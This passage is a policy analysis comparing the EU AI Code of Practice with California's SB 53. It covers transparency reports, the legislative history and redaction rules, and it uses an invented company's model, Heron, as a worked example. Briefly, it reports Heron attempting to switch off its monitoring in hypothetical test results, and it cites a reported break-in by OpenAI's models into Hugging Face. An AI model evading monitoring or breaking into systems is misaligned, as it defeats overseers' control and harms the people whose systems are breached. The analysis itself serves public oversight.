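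"Similarly safe or safer" means compared with an older reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The reference can be a model that has already been through the full process. It can also be any model released before the Code's publication, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. OpenAI made a looser argument of this kind in 2025 when it declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. Under the Code, the company would have to support that argument with evidence for each risk in a Model Report.

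### What the public gets to see

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories may remove details that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish any summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

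The Code does not define when publication is necessary. One could argue that it nearly always is, since outside researchers may spot mistakes that the company and the AI Office missed, or that it rarely is, since the Office already has the full report. The Code also sets no deadline for publication.

The summaries have been hard to tell apart from other documents. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its framework under the Code, and publishes details of its assessments of particular models in system cards or similar documents at launch. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published a separate document presented as the summary of a Model Report.

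### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of this. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

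*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

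CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27. The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It postpones the Act's rules for certain "high-risk" systems to December 2027 or later, but seems to leave the duties for general-purpose models intact. Your AI Reference, an anonymous website and not a strong source, described the political agreement in May as leaving the core obligations for these models unchanged. The Commission's announcement at the end of July, summarized in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), is consistent with that account.

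Companies are still getting guidance on what the Code means. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment about who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

There are good reasons to keep the reports confidential. A full account of a model's safeguards and their weaknesses would help anyone trying to get around them, and a six-month development plan would interest competitors. If companies had to publish everything, they would probably write less down. Charnock and colleagues, who write about models that companies use internally, recommend giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive details. As an example of what close access can achieve, they cite a researcher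 from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The AI Office can also test a model itself, which matters because published results often lack the information needed to repeat them. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at only 36. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

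Because Model Reports are confidential, outsiders would probably never know if a signatory sent the AI Office a poor one, or none at all. Journalists and campaigners were able to complain about the late and missing reports of 2025 because companies had promised to publish them. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but it helps only if someone inside the company is willing to use it.

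A confidential channel also does not ensure that the regulator hears first. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. OpenAI may simply have published the post before its report was due, since the Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

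The Code comes close to requiring both a detailed report for the regulator and a public one that anyone can check, but its condition on publishing summaries weakens the public requirement. People in Europe who want to know how a company assessed a new model still depend largely on what the company chooses to publish or what California requires it to publish.

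## How California's draft was narrowed, 2024 to September 2025

Under the European Code, a company sends the regulator its reasons for releasing a model. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to publish those reasons on their websites, along with the results of their risk assessments and how much access they had given outside evaluators. The version that passed in September dropped the requirement to explain the release decision and requires only summaries of the assessments, their results and the outside evaluators' involvement.

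### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some heavily fine-tuned versions of them. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, publish a redacted copy, and show the Attorney General the full text on request. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage.

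From 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, according to Inside Global Tech. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of using a model or making it available, and every year after that. The statement would have had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and whether the protocol was sufficient. It was the closest equivalent to a transparency report in SB 1047, but it would have gone to the state and could have arrived a month after launch. Although SB 1047 was far stricter than SB 53 about what companies could do, it did not require a public report with every release.

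The penalties were also heavier. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage could have been fined up to 10 percent of what it spent on computing power for training, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. These figures come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill for a July 16 hearing.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of size to decide which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law based on size could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed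 with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not object to making companies publish their safety plans.

SB 53 does little to answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, because it also selects models by computing power. SB 1047 would have required the companies it covered to meet a legal standard of safety before releasing a model. SB 53 instead requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk.

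### The experts' report and Anthropic's proposal

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to study the regulation of frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Because Li had lobbied against SB 1047, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) calls it surprising how closely the group's draft followed the vetoed bill's principles.

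The group published the final version of its report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on June 17, 2025. In passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the group wanted the public to know what risks a model poses, what the developer does about them, and how those measures relate to the risks. It also wanted to see "safety cases", a company's arguments for concluding that a model is safe enough. One precedent it cited was the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI companies likewise know more about their own models than anyone else.

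But developers can disclose only what they have found out, so the group called outside assessment "essential". It distinguished contractors, whom a developer hires, from third parties with no commercial ties to it. Thousands of independent people are willing to look for risks, and their backgrounds are more varied than those of any company's staff. However, commenters on the group's draft had pointed out that outside evaluation was immature, lacked agreed standards, and often failed because evaluators could not get access to the models.

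The group thought companies could usually make general information about risks public, but should first share details of a specific weakness with those able to fix it. It was also wary of simple thresholds. It concluded that computing power might serve as an easy first filter, but that tests of company size could miss small firms with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek.

Anthropic published its own proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, on July 7. It suggested limiting transparency rules to companies above a certain size, possibly $100 million in annual revenue. The Assembly committee borrowed that figure nine days later, despite the working group's doubts about size thresholds.

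### The July draft

When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, it was mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and did not mention transparency reports. On July 8, Wiener added most of the disclosure rules. He called the result "a working draft", and MultiState reported that he ended one message about the changes with "No liability". The bill would penalize companies for failing to publish or report, but not for harm their models did.

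The July 8 text required a developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, containing:

- the results of its risk assessments, the steps it took to address the risks, and the results of any tests of its safeguards;
- the same information for assessments by outsiders under contract to it;
- how long those outsiders had the model before release and how far their access went, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could tell the public or the government;
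- if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk", the reasons for going ahead, how the company reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments it relied on.

The final item required a company to explain a release only if the company first accepted that the release posed a catastrophic risk, which few would do in writing. The committee removed that condition on July 16, so every release the bill covered would need an explanation. A company could reuse an earlier explanation if its reasons had not materially changed.

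Wiener accepted several other committee amendments, under which companies would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous and disclose in each transparency report whether the model had reached one and what they had done about it. They would also have to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed to two system cards from April 2025, in which Google and OpenAI had described how close their models were to such thresholds. If companies published the thresholds, outside experts could run their own tests against them.

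Another amendment concerned shutting models down. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to do so, but SB 53 would only have required them to disclose in their safety protocols whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. The disclosure did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, because developers cannot recall them.

From 2030, each large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had substantially followed its protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge that. The committee thought that companies should not judge their own compliance, but it delayed the audits to give the auditing industry time to grow. Finally, the $100 million revenue test removed smaller companies from all of the bill's disclosure rules.

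### The September rewrite

Wiener's bill changed again on September 5. At a hearing on September 11, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that the amendments were so substantial that the Assembly's rules required the bill to return to her committee, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 the next day, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

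The table compares the September bill with the July draft, including the committee's amendments.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the full report | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in yearly revenue | The same, but with more than $500 million, counting affiliates |
| Which of their models | All foundation models that their safety protocol covers | Only models above 10^26 operations |
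| Risk assessments | Results, with an explanation of how the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Danger thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the company did | Not listed |
| Outside evaluators | Results of contracted assessments; time and extent of access; independence; constraints | A summary of how far they were involved |
| Decision to release | Reasons, process, and limitations of the assessments | Not required |
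| Basic release facts | Not required | Required |
| Smaller developers of frontier models | No report | Basic release facts |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public, on the developer's website | Summaries, filed with the state in confidence |
| Ability to shut the model down | Disclosed in the safety protocol | Not listed |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

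Legislators may not have realized how much the September draft had cut. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis of that draft, describes a transparency report that discloses whether the model reached any risk thresholds. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote that companies would have to disclose thresholds in their reports and document what they did when a model exceeded them. The bill's list of required contents no longer included either item. A summary of test results might well mention thresholds, but the bill did not require it to. The Senate analysis also reprinted a letter in which the bill's sponsors praised the section on companies' reasons for release, which the September draft had dropped.

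### What supporters and opponents wanted

Supporters argued that the bill mostly required what responsible companies were already doing. The Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July that the duties were minimal compared with the companies' voluntary practices. Anthropic endorsed the narrower September version on similar grounds. It preferred a federal law, but feared that without legal requirements companies would cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The late and missing reports of 2025 suggest this fear was reasonable.

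The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought that detailed transparency reports would help both competitors and attackers. It argued that even explaining why a company had redacted a passage might reveal something useful. The group also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in the July draft.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also made the security argument, comparing the required account of a company's cybersecurity to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. That is a fair worry about the safety protocol, which the July draft required "in specific detail". It is a weaker objection to the transparency report, because companies could redact anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

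The Chamber's coalition also proposed abolishing the transparency report and having companies rely on their model cards instead, with "only a high-level summary of evaluations and the involvement of third-party assessments". The September bill kept the name "transparency report" but came very close to this proposal. It let companies put the information in a model card or system card and replaced the detailed items with summaries.

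Opponents won other changes. They had complained that the definition of catastrophic risk covered publicly available information, federal operations and cases where the model made no material contribution, and the September bill excluded all three to some degree. They had asked for an intent requirement for false statements, and got an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

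The Chamber's coalition still opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. It wanted the law to focus on dangerous capabilities instead of company size, give developers 60 days to correct violations, and require less frequent reports on internal use. It also worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal those reports from the state.

### What the changes cost readers and saved developers

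Requiring summaries instead of results lowered the legal minimum more than it changed what the most open companies publish. Under the July draft, a company that had run cybersecurity tests like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to publish the results and explain why they supported its conclusion. Under the September bill, it could describe the tests in general terms and say that the model had stayed below the critical level. This saves the company some writing and some difficult questions, but gives readers less evidence to check.

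The July draft would have let readers compare companies' reasons for releasing their models, including the weaknesses each company saw in its own tests. Losing those reasons matters because two companies could see the same test results and make opposite decisions. The extra work would have been modest for companies that have signed the European Code, since they prepare a similar justification for the AI Office. But lawyers and journalists could quote a published justification after an accident, so companies might have responded with cautious boilerplate, which the rule on reusing answers would have made easy. The public lost useful information, though perhaps less than the wording of the July draft suggests.

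Deleting the details about evaluators is harder to defend. An outside group that spends three weeks with a model whose safeguards are switched off can learn much more than one that spends two days with the finished product, but a company can now describe both as outside testing. The company already knows how long the testers had and what they agreed not to disclose, so writing this down would take only a few minutes, and the information would rarely help an attacker. The deletion mainly protects the company from embarrassment if it gave testers poor access.

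The July draft also covered the findings of outside evaluators working under contract. That version would probably have required Google to publish, subject to redactions, the external test results missing from its Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The September bill requires a summary of the evaluators' involvement, and covers their findings only to the extent that they form part of the company's own assessments.

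Readers lost little direct information when the audits were dropped. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General only a high-level summary, which the public could not have requested, and the Attorney General's yearly report would have combined these summaries without naming companies. The main benefit would have been indirect, since a company that expects an audit has a reason to follow its own protocol. Developers avoided the fees and the need to open their internal records, though neither would have begun until 2030. Illinois has since revived the idea of requiring audits.

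The final law gives the public no direct access to assessments of models that companies use internally. The July draft would have required each developer to publish them on its website, on a schedule it set. The committee considered this especially important because the most serious risks may appear well before a release. Confidential filing still informs the state and protects companies from revealing unreleased models to competitors, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the assessments for mistakes.

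Changes to the definitions also reduced what a transparency report has to discuss. The July draft included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so a fraud spread over many cases could have counted if the losses were large enough. It also covered models that only assist human attackers in a cyberattack. The September bill covers neither case. It also dropped models trained with less than 10^26 operations, even those from large developers, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be dangerous. The July draft had let a company exclude a smaller model that posed no material catastrophic risk, but the company had to explain how it made such exclusions.

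The range of incidents that developers must report also narrowed. Under the July draft, theft of a model's weights counted as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and so did a loss of control that damaged property. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have been a stronger candidate for a report under that wording.

The highest penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but on paper the September bill is tougher on late reports, which were a common failing in 2025. In the earlier draft, the $10 million penalty applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company that published a report late without creating such a risk faced at most $100,000 if it knew the report was late, and $10,000 if it didn't. If it didn't know, it could avoid the penalty for a first violation by publishing within 30 days of a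 warning. The September bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and has no grace period.

Smaller developers' duties changed between drafts. Saltmarsh, the hypothetical start-up with $90 million in sales and a model just over the threshold, would have owed a full report under the July 8 text if its reinforcement learning counted toward the total. The committee's amendments made clear that such training did count, but under the new revenue test Saltmarsh owed nothing. The September text required it to publish the basic release facts. A company with $300 million in sales would have owed the full report in July, but only those basic facts in September.

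## What California's law requires a report to contain

Section 22757.12(c) of SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic facts about a new model, and requires large developers to add four summaries. The facts are easy to supply, but it is harder to tell what the summaries must include, because the law does not define "summary" and because a company mostly has to report on what it promised to do in its own frontier AI framework.

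An invented report makes this easier to see. Pinecrest, the hypothetical company with $4 billion in sales, releases its model in March 2027 under the name Heron. Its framework makes four promises that matter here:

- Pinecrest will test every new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, its ability to hack, and its tendency to evade control.
- A model is at "Level 1" in biology if Pinecrest cannot rule out that it would substantially help someone with a biology degree to make a known pathogen. Pinecrest will release such a model only with safeguards that block dangerous answers.
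- Outside evaluators will take part in the biology tests.
- A safety committee will review the results and the safeguards before each release.

A real framework has to cover more than this, but four promises are enough to fill in a report.

### The seven facts

| Item | Pinecrest's entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | The address of Pinecrest's home page |
| A way to contact the developer | A web form and an email address |
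| Release date | March 9, 2027 |
| Languages | English, Spanish, Mandarin and 31 others, which the report names |
| Kinds of output | Text and images |
| Intended uses | Writing, programming, research and customer service |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | No use for weapons, fraud or breaking into computers; users must be at least 18 |

Saltmarsh, the start-up with an identical model, could publish the same seven entries and stop there.

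Listing the developer's website is nearly redundant, since the report must be posted there, but it helps someone who finds a copy elsewhere or uses the model through another company's cloud service. The report must also provide a mechanism that "enables a natural person to communicate" with the developer. The "natural person" is the sender, so the company doesn't have to have a human read the message, or reply at all. The law doesn't require a separate address for safety problems, so a researcher who found a way around Heron's safeguards might have to use the same contact address as a customer with a billing question.

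Readers need both the model's release date and the date the company published the report to check whether the report was on time. SB 53 does not require the company to state the publication date, so outsiders may have to look for old copies of the page in a web archive.

"Languages supported" could mean the languages in which the company has tested the model or those in which it gives decent answers. Under either reading, the entry doesn't show whether the safeguards work in all 34. The next item covers only the model's outputs. Heron can also interpret photographs, so a user could show it a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, but Pinecrest does not have to mention this. The European documentation form covers inputs as well. The California item also doesn't clearly cover a model's ability to act. A model that operates a computer usually does so by writing commands, so "text" may be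 a truthful entry for a model that can browse the web, run programs and send email.

Heron's intended uses, like those on Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, rule out almost nothing. The restrictions are more useful because a business can check whether its plans would break them, and a critic can compare what Pinecrest forbids with what Heron will do on request. But the law requires Pinecrest to disclose only "generally applicable" restrictions. If Pinecrest gave one government laboratory permission to use Heron for pathogen research that the ordinary terms forbid, it could leave that permission out of the report. It could also leave out how it detects violations and how many accounts it has closed.

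### How detailed a summary has to be

SB 53 sets no minimum length for the four summaries and lists no figures they must contain. Law firms have described the duty in somewhat stronger terms than the law itself. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* refers to "detailed public transparency reports" that cover a model's capabilities and the measures taken against its risks. A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* includes "mitigation steps" in its list. The law does not use the word "detailed" for these reports, and it does not list capabilities or mitigation as separate items. The California Assembly committee that analyzed the September wording called it a "very light-touch approach", which seems more accurate.

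A judge could still reject an uninformative summary, because the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings and, near the end, told courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. But the Legislature removed the July draft's requirements for specific details, so a judge would probably hesitate to restore them.

The law also encourages developers to match or exceed "industry best practices" in their reports, but it does not require this or specify what those practices are. For biology and chemistry tests, the most developed candidate is the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover what the test measures, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities,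 how well the model and people did, and what the company concluded. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and a few sentences are enough to satisfy many of them. A high score means that readers have enough information to judge the test, but a report can score highly even if the test was poor or the model is unsafe.

A company can make a best practice legally binding on itself by promising in its framework to follow it. If Pinecrest promised to follow the STREAM checklist, a report that ignored the checklist would violate the framework and therefore the law. The law also requires the framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but a company that describes its approach vaguely commits itself to little.

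### Risk assessments and their results

The first summary covers "assessments of catastrophic risks" that the company conducted under its framework. Pinecrest could write one sentence: "We assessed Heron for catastrophic risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, as our framework requires." An informative version of the biology part alone might read:

> Heron answered 120 open-ended questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. We use this test because beginners often fail at such problems even with written instructions. Three people with doctorates in microbiology graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The version we tested had no safeguards and was ten days older than the one we released, but was otherwise nearly identical. We decided in advance that a score below 40 percent would rule out Level 1.

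Each detail would help a reader interpret the score. Open-ended questions don't supply answer options, which can tip a model toward the right choice on a multiple-choice test. Removing the safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it could answer correctly, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company that reports only tests with safeguards in place can make its model look less dangerous than it is. Setting the 40 percent line beforehand stops Pinecrest from moving it after seeing the result.

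The law appears to allow the one-sentence version, since naming the subjects of three assessments arguably summarizes them, though poorly.

The second summary covers the results. The thin version is "Heron reached Level 1 in biology and stayed below our thresholds in cybersecurity and loss of control." A fuller one might be:

> On biology questions, Heron averaged 58 percent over five runs (range 55 to 61 percent). Twelve virologists, each with two hours and internet access, averaged 46 percent on the same questions. We therefore cannot rule out Level 1. In cybersecurity, Heron broke into 3 of 10 simulated company networks, below our threshold of 6. In 400 trials of its behavior under supervision, it tried twice to switch off the monitoring and failed both times. One member of our safety committee thought this already justified stronger monitoring.

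A reader learns from this that Heron beat the experts by 12 percentage points, that its hacking score was halfway to the threshold, and that someone inside the company was worried about its attempts to evade monitoring. The thin version leaves out all of this, but the law seems to allow it too. It still has some use, because a reader can look up Level 1 in Pinecrest's framework to find out what the company thinks the model might do.

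Pinecrest would find it much harder to defend writing only "We found the risks of releasing Heron acceptable." The law requires the results of the assessments, and this sentence gives only a conclusion about the release. A reader couldn't tell from it that the biology tests had gone badly.

Both summaries cover only assessments that Pinecrest made under its framework. Suppose its researchers also tested whether Heron could persuade people to hand over their savings. The framework does not require such a test, so Pinecrest can leave the result out, even if it is alarming. If Pinecrest had skipped the hacking tests, which the framework requires, it would have had no assessment to summarize, but it would have broken its framework, and the gap in the report would help outsiders notice the violation.

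So two companies can release equally dangerous models and be required to publish very different reports. A company whose framework promises only "appropriate testing for severe risks" could run one small test, describe it in a line and comply. A company that makes precise commitments gives the public more information, but also gives the Attorney General more to enforce against it. According to Ziosi and co-authors, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. In the November recommendations, the Governor of California has proposed the more drastic step of having the state set the baseline itself.

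### Outside evaluators

The third summary covers "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Pinecrest's short version could be "Independent experts took part in our biology tests." With a few more facts, which Pinecrest already has, it could write:

> We paid the Wexcombe Institute to run its own biology tests. Its staff had a version of Heron without safeguards for 15 working days, and they agreed that we could not rule out Level 1. They may publish their report once we have checked it for dangerous details. A second group spent two days trying to get past the safeguards on the released version. Nobody outside Pinecrest tested Heron for hacking or loss of control.

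The last sentence is probably the most valuable, because readers might otherwise assume that outsiders had tested everything.

The word "extent" determines how much of this the law requires. A&O Shearman's list omits it and has only "the involvement of third-party evaluators", which a company could cover by saying whether it used any. But "extent" normally means an amount. On that reading, "Independent experts took part" would not be enough, because it would be true of both an hour's conversation and a three-month investigation. "One outside organization tested Heron for biological risk, and none tested it for other risks" would probably be enough. It gives the scope of the outside work, though not how much time or access the testers had.

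SB 53 doesn't define "third-party evaluator" either, so the term would seem to cover both a contractor Pinecrest chose and paid and a university team with no ties to the company. Pinecrest doesn't have to disclose which kind it used. It also doesn't have to publish what the evaluators found, unless their work was part of an assessment it made under its framework.

### Safeguards and other steps

A report must describe a safeguard if the company's framework required it for that model, though the list has no separate item for safeguards. The fourth summary covers anything else the company did to meet its framework's requirements for the model, and SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company applies mitigations when its assessments find a dangerous capability.

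Pinecrest's framework requires safeguards before the release of any model that reaches Level 1. Heron reached Level 1, so the report has to mention that Pinecrest installed them. If Heron had stayed below Level 1 and Pinecrest had installed the same safeguards out of caution, the report could leave them out because the framework would not have required them. If Pinecrest had promised only "safeguards that we consider appropriate" in its framework, it could simply report that it had applied the safeguards it considered appropriate. So a model may have safeguards that its report doesn't mention, although companies usually like to take credit for them.

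For Heron, a thin fourth summary would be "We applied our Level 1 safeguards, and our safety committee reviewed the results before release." An informative one would explain whether the safeguards work:

> A second, smaller model checks every biology question and answer. In our tests it stopped 97 percent of 2,000 dangerous requests in English but only 88 percent of the same requests in our other languages. It also blocked about 1 in 150 harmless requests. The outside group that attacked the safeguards got past them once, and we have since blocked the method it used. Our safety committee approved the release on March 2 by five votes to one.

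The thin version appears to satisfy the law, since it names both steps. A company that wrote only "We took all other steps that our framework requires" would have a weaker case that it had complied, because that sentence doesn't summarize any step. Even the thin version has some value, because if the committee had never met, Pinecrest would have made a false statement about its framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

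### When to publish, and in what form

A developer must publish the report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It can do both at the same time, and it does not need anyone's approval or have to give outsiders time to read the report first. But the law does not allow the extra 15 business days that the European Code does, and large developers must publish their summaries by the same deadline as the rest of the report.

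Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the duty applies when the developer makes the model available to a third party, which can be well before the public launch. Suppose Pinecrest lets 30 companies build Heron into their products on February 15, before the public launch on March 9. Those companies are third parties, so the report is due on February 15, even though it would reveal an unannounced product. If the companies were mainly helping Pinecrest find faults, the exception for evaluation would apply and the report could wait until March 9. Many early-access programs serve both purposes, and the due date then depends on which one was "primary". A company that wants to keep a launch secret therefore has a reason to describe such a program as testing.

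A company must publish its report by the time it releases the model, when some assessments may be unfinished. SB 53 requires a summary of assessments that the company has "conducted", so one still under way at launch might not appear. Whether the company may release the model before finishing an assessment depends on its framework. Pinecrest could not, because its committee has to review the results first. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing how long a company had to interpret its test results before release. California does not require this, although a review that lasted an afternoon should worry readers more than one that lasted a month.

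A developer may publish the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card", and the document need not use the words "transparency report". This spares companies that already publish long system cards from writing everything twice, and it lets them explain their tests in context. But readers may have to search for the required information, because the law requires neither a fixed order nor an index. The seven facts and the part about outside evaluators could be more than a hundred pages apart. The report itself should be easy to find, since the law requires developers to publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites.

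The rule on system cards treats the seven facts and the four summaries separately, so a company could probably put the facts on a product page and the summaries in the card. If the report only links to a usage policy that lists the restrictions, it is debatable whether the report "contains" them, so a cautious company would copy the main ones into the card.

A developer can publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, instead of a separate report, and the more natural reading of the law is that this document has to meet the same deadline. The wording leaves some doubt because a developer that does this "shall be deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph", and those paragraphs set both the deadline and the required contents. Read very literally, this would let a company publish a system card six weeks late and still comply. The Legislature is very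 unlikely to have meant that, since it wanted "timely" information and told courts to interpret the law with its purposes in mind.

### Redacting a biology test

Some details of Pinecrest's biology test would help an attacker, and SB 53 lets the company remove them. The law permits redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. It doesn't have to send that information to the state, so the main effect of the five-year rule is to preserve evidence that the Attorney General might later want to see.

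Suppose Pinecrest wants to show readers one of its 120 questions and Heron's answer. The table sorts what Pinecrest might publish about the test.

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | What Pinecrest could do |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the virus, and the laboratory steps in Heron's answer | Yes | Redact on grounds of public safety |
| The particular techniques at which Heron beat the experts | Probably, since they show which tasks to give it | Redact, or describe in general terms |
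| How the outside group got past the safeguards | Yes, if the method might still work | Redact on grounds of public safety or cybersecurity |
| The other 119 questions | Some of them | Withhold, perhaps also as trade secrets |
| The number of questions, the grading method and the experts' scores | Hardly | Publish |
| Heron's overall score and the 40 percent line | Hardly | Publish |

Pinecrest could replace the first item with "We removed the name of a virus and about 300 words of laboratory instructions, which could help someone grow it." That gives the character of the redaction and the reason for it. The STREAM paper redacts its sample question in a similar way. It keeps the outline of the task, blacks out the pathogen and the genetic changes, and gives the number of missing steps and words and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

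A company would have a weak case for redacting even the overall score on the grounds that a high one advertises the model to anyone who wants a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues take this kind of risk seriously, but anyone looking for a capable model can try the newest ones, and the law requires a redaction to be necessary.

The STREAM paper recommends that developers show details that must stay secret to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Readers would then know that someone without a stake in the release had seen the evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, so this would require little that is new. California's law neither requires nor prohibits such a statement.

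The redaction rules apply when a company removes information from a document, but not when it writes a summary that leaves the information out from the start. Pinecrest could write only that Heron "performed strongly on a test of laboratory knowledge." It would have redacted nothing, so it would have nothing to describe, justify or keep for five years. A company that publishes a detailed account with a few redactions takes on duties that a vaguer company avoids. This may be unavoidable in a law that requires only summaries, but it gives companies a perverse incentive to disclose less.

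### What a report can leave out

Pinecrest's report could contain all eleven items, in their informative versions, and still omit:

- the data it used to train Heron;
- the computing power, energy and water that training took, and the number of parameters;
- what kinds of input Heron accepts and which tools it can operate;
- how often it makes things up, and whether it works worse for some groups of people;
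- its effects on users' privacy, jobs or mental health, including children's;
- its usefulness for fraud, where each case is small;
- how Pinecrest used the model internally before release;
- why Pinecrest decided to release it.

Other rules partly fill some of these gaps. A separate California law, mentioned in SB 53's opening summary, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The state also receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. However, reports need not state the computing power used to train a model, which is awkward because that figure determines whether SB 53 applies to the model.

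The four summaries concern catastrophic risk, so a report that meets only the legal minimum leaves out everyday harms. A parent won't learn from it how Heron talks to a depressed teenager, nor will an employer learn whether Heron ranks job applicants fairly. Many companies discuss such matters in their system cards anyway, but they can leave them out of the next card without breaking this law, unless their frameworks promise to include them.

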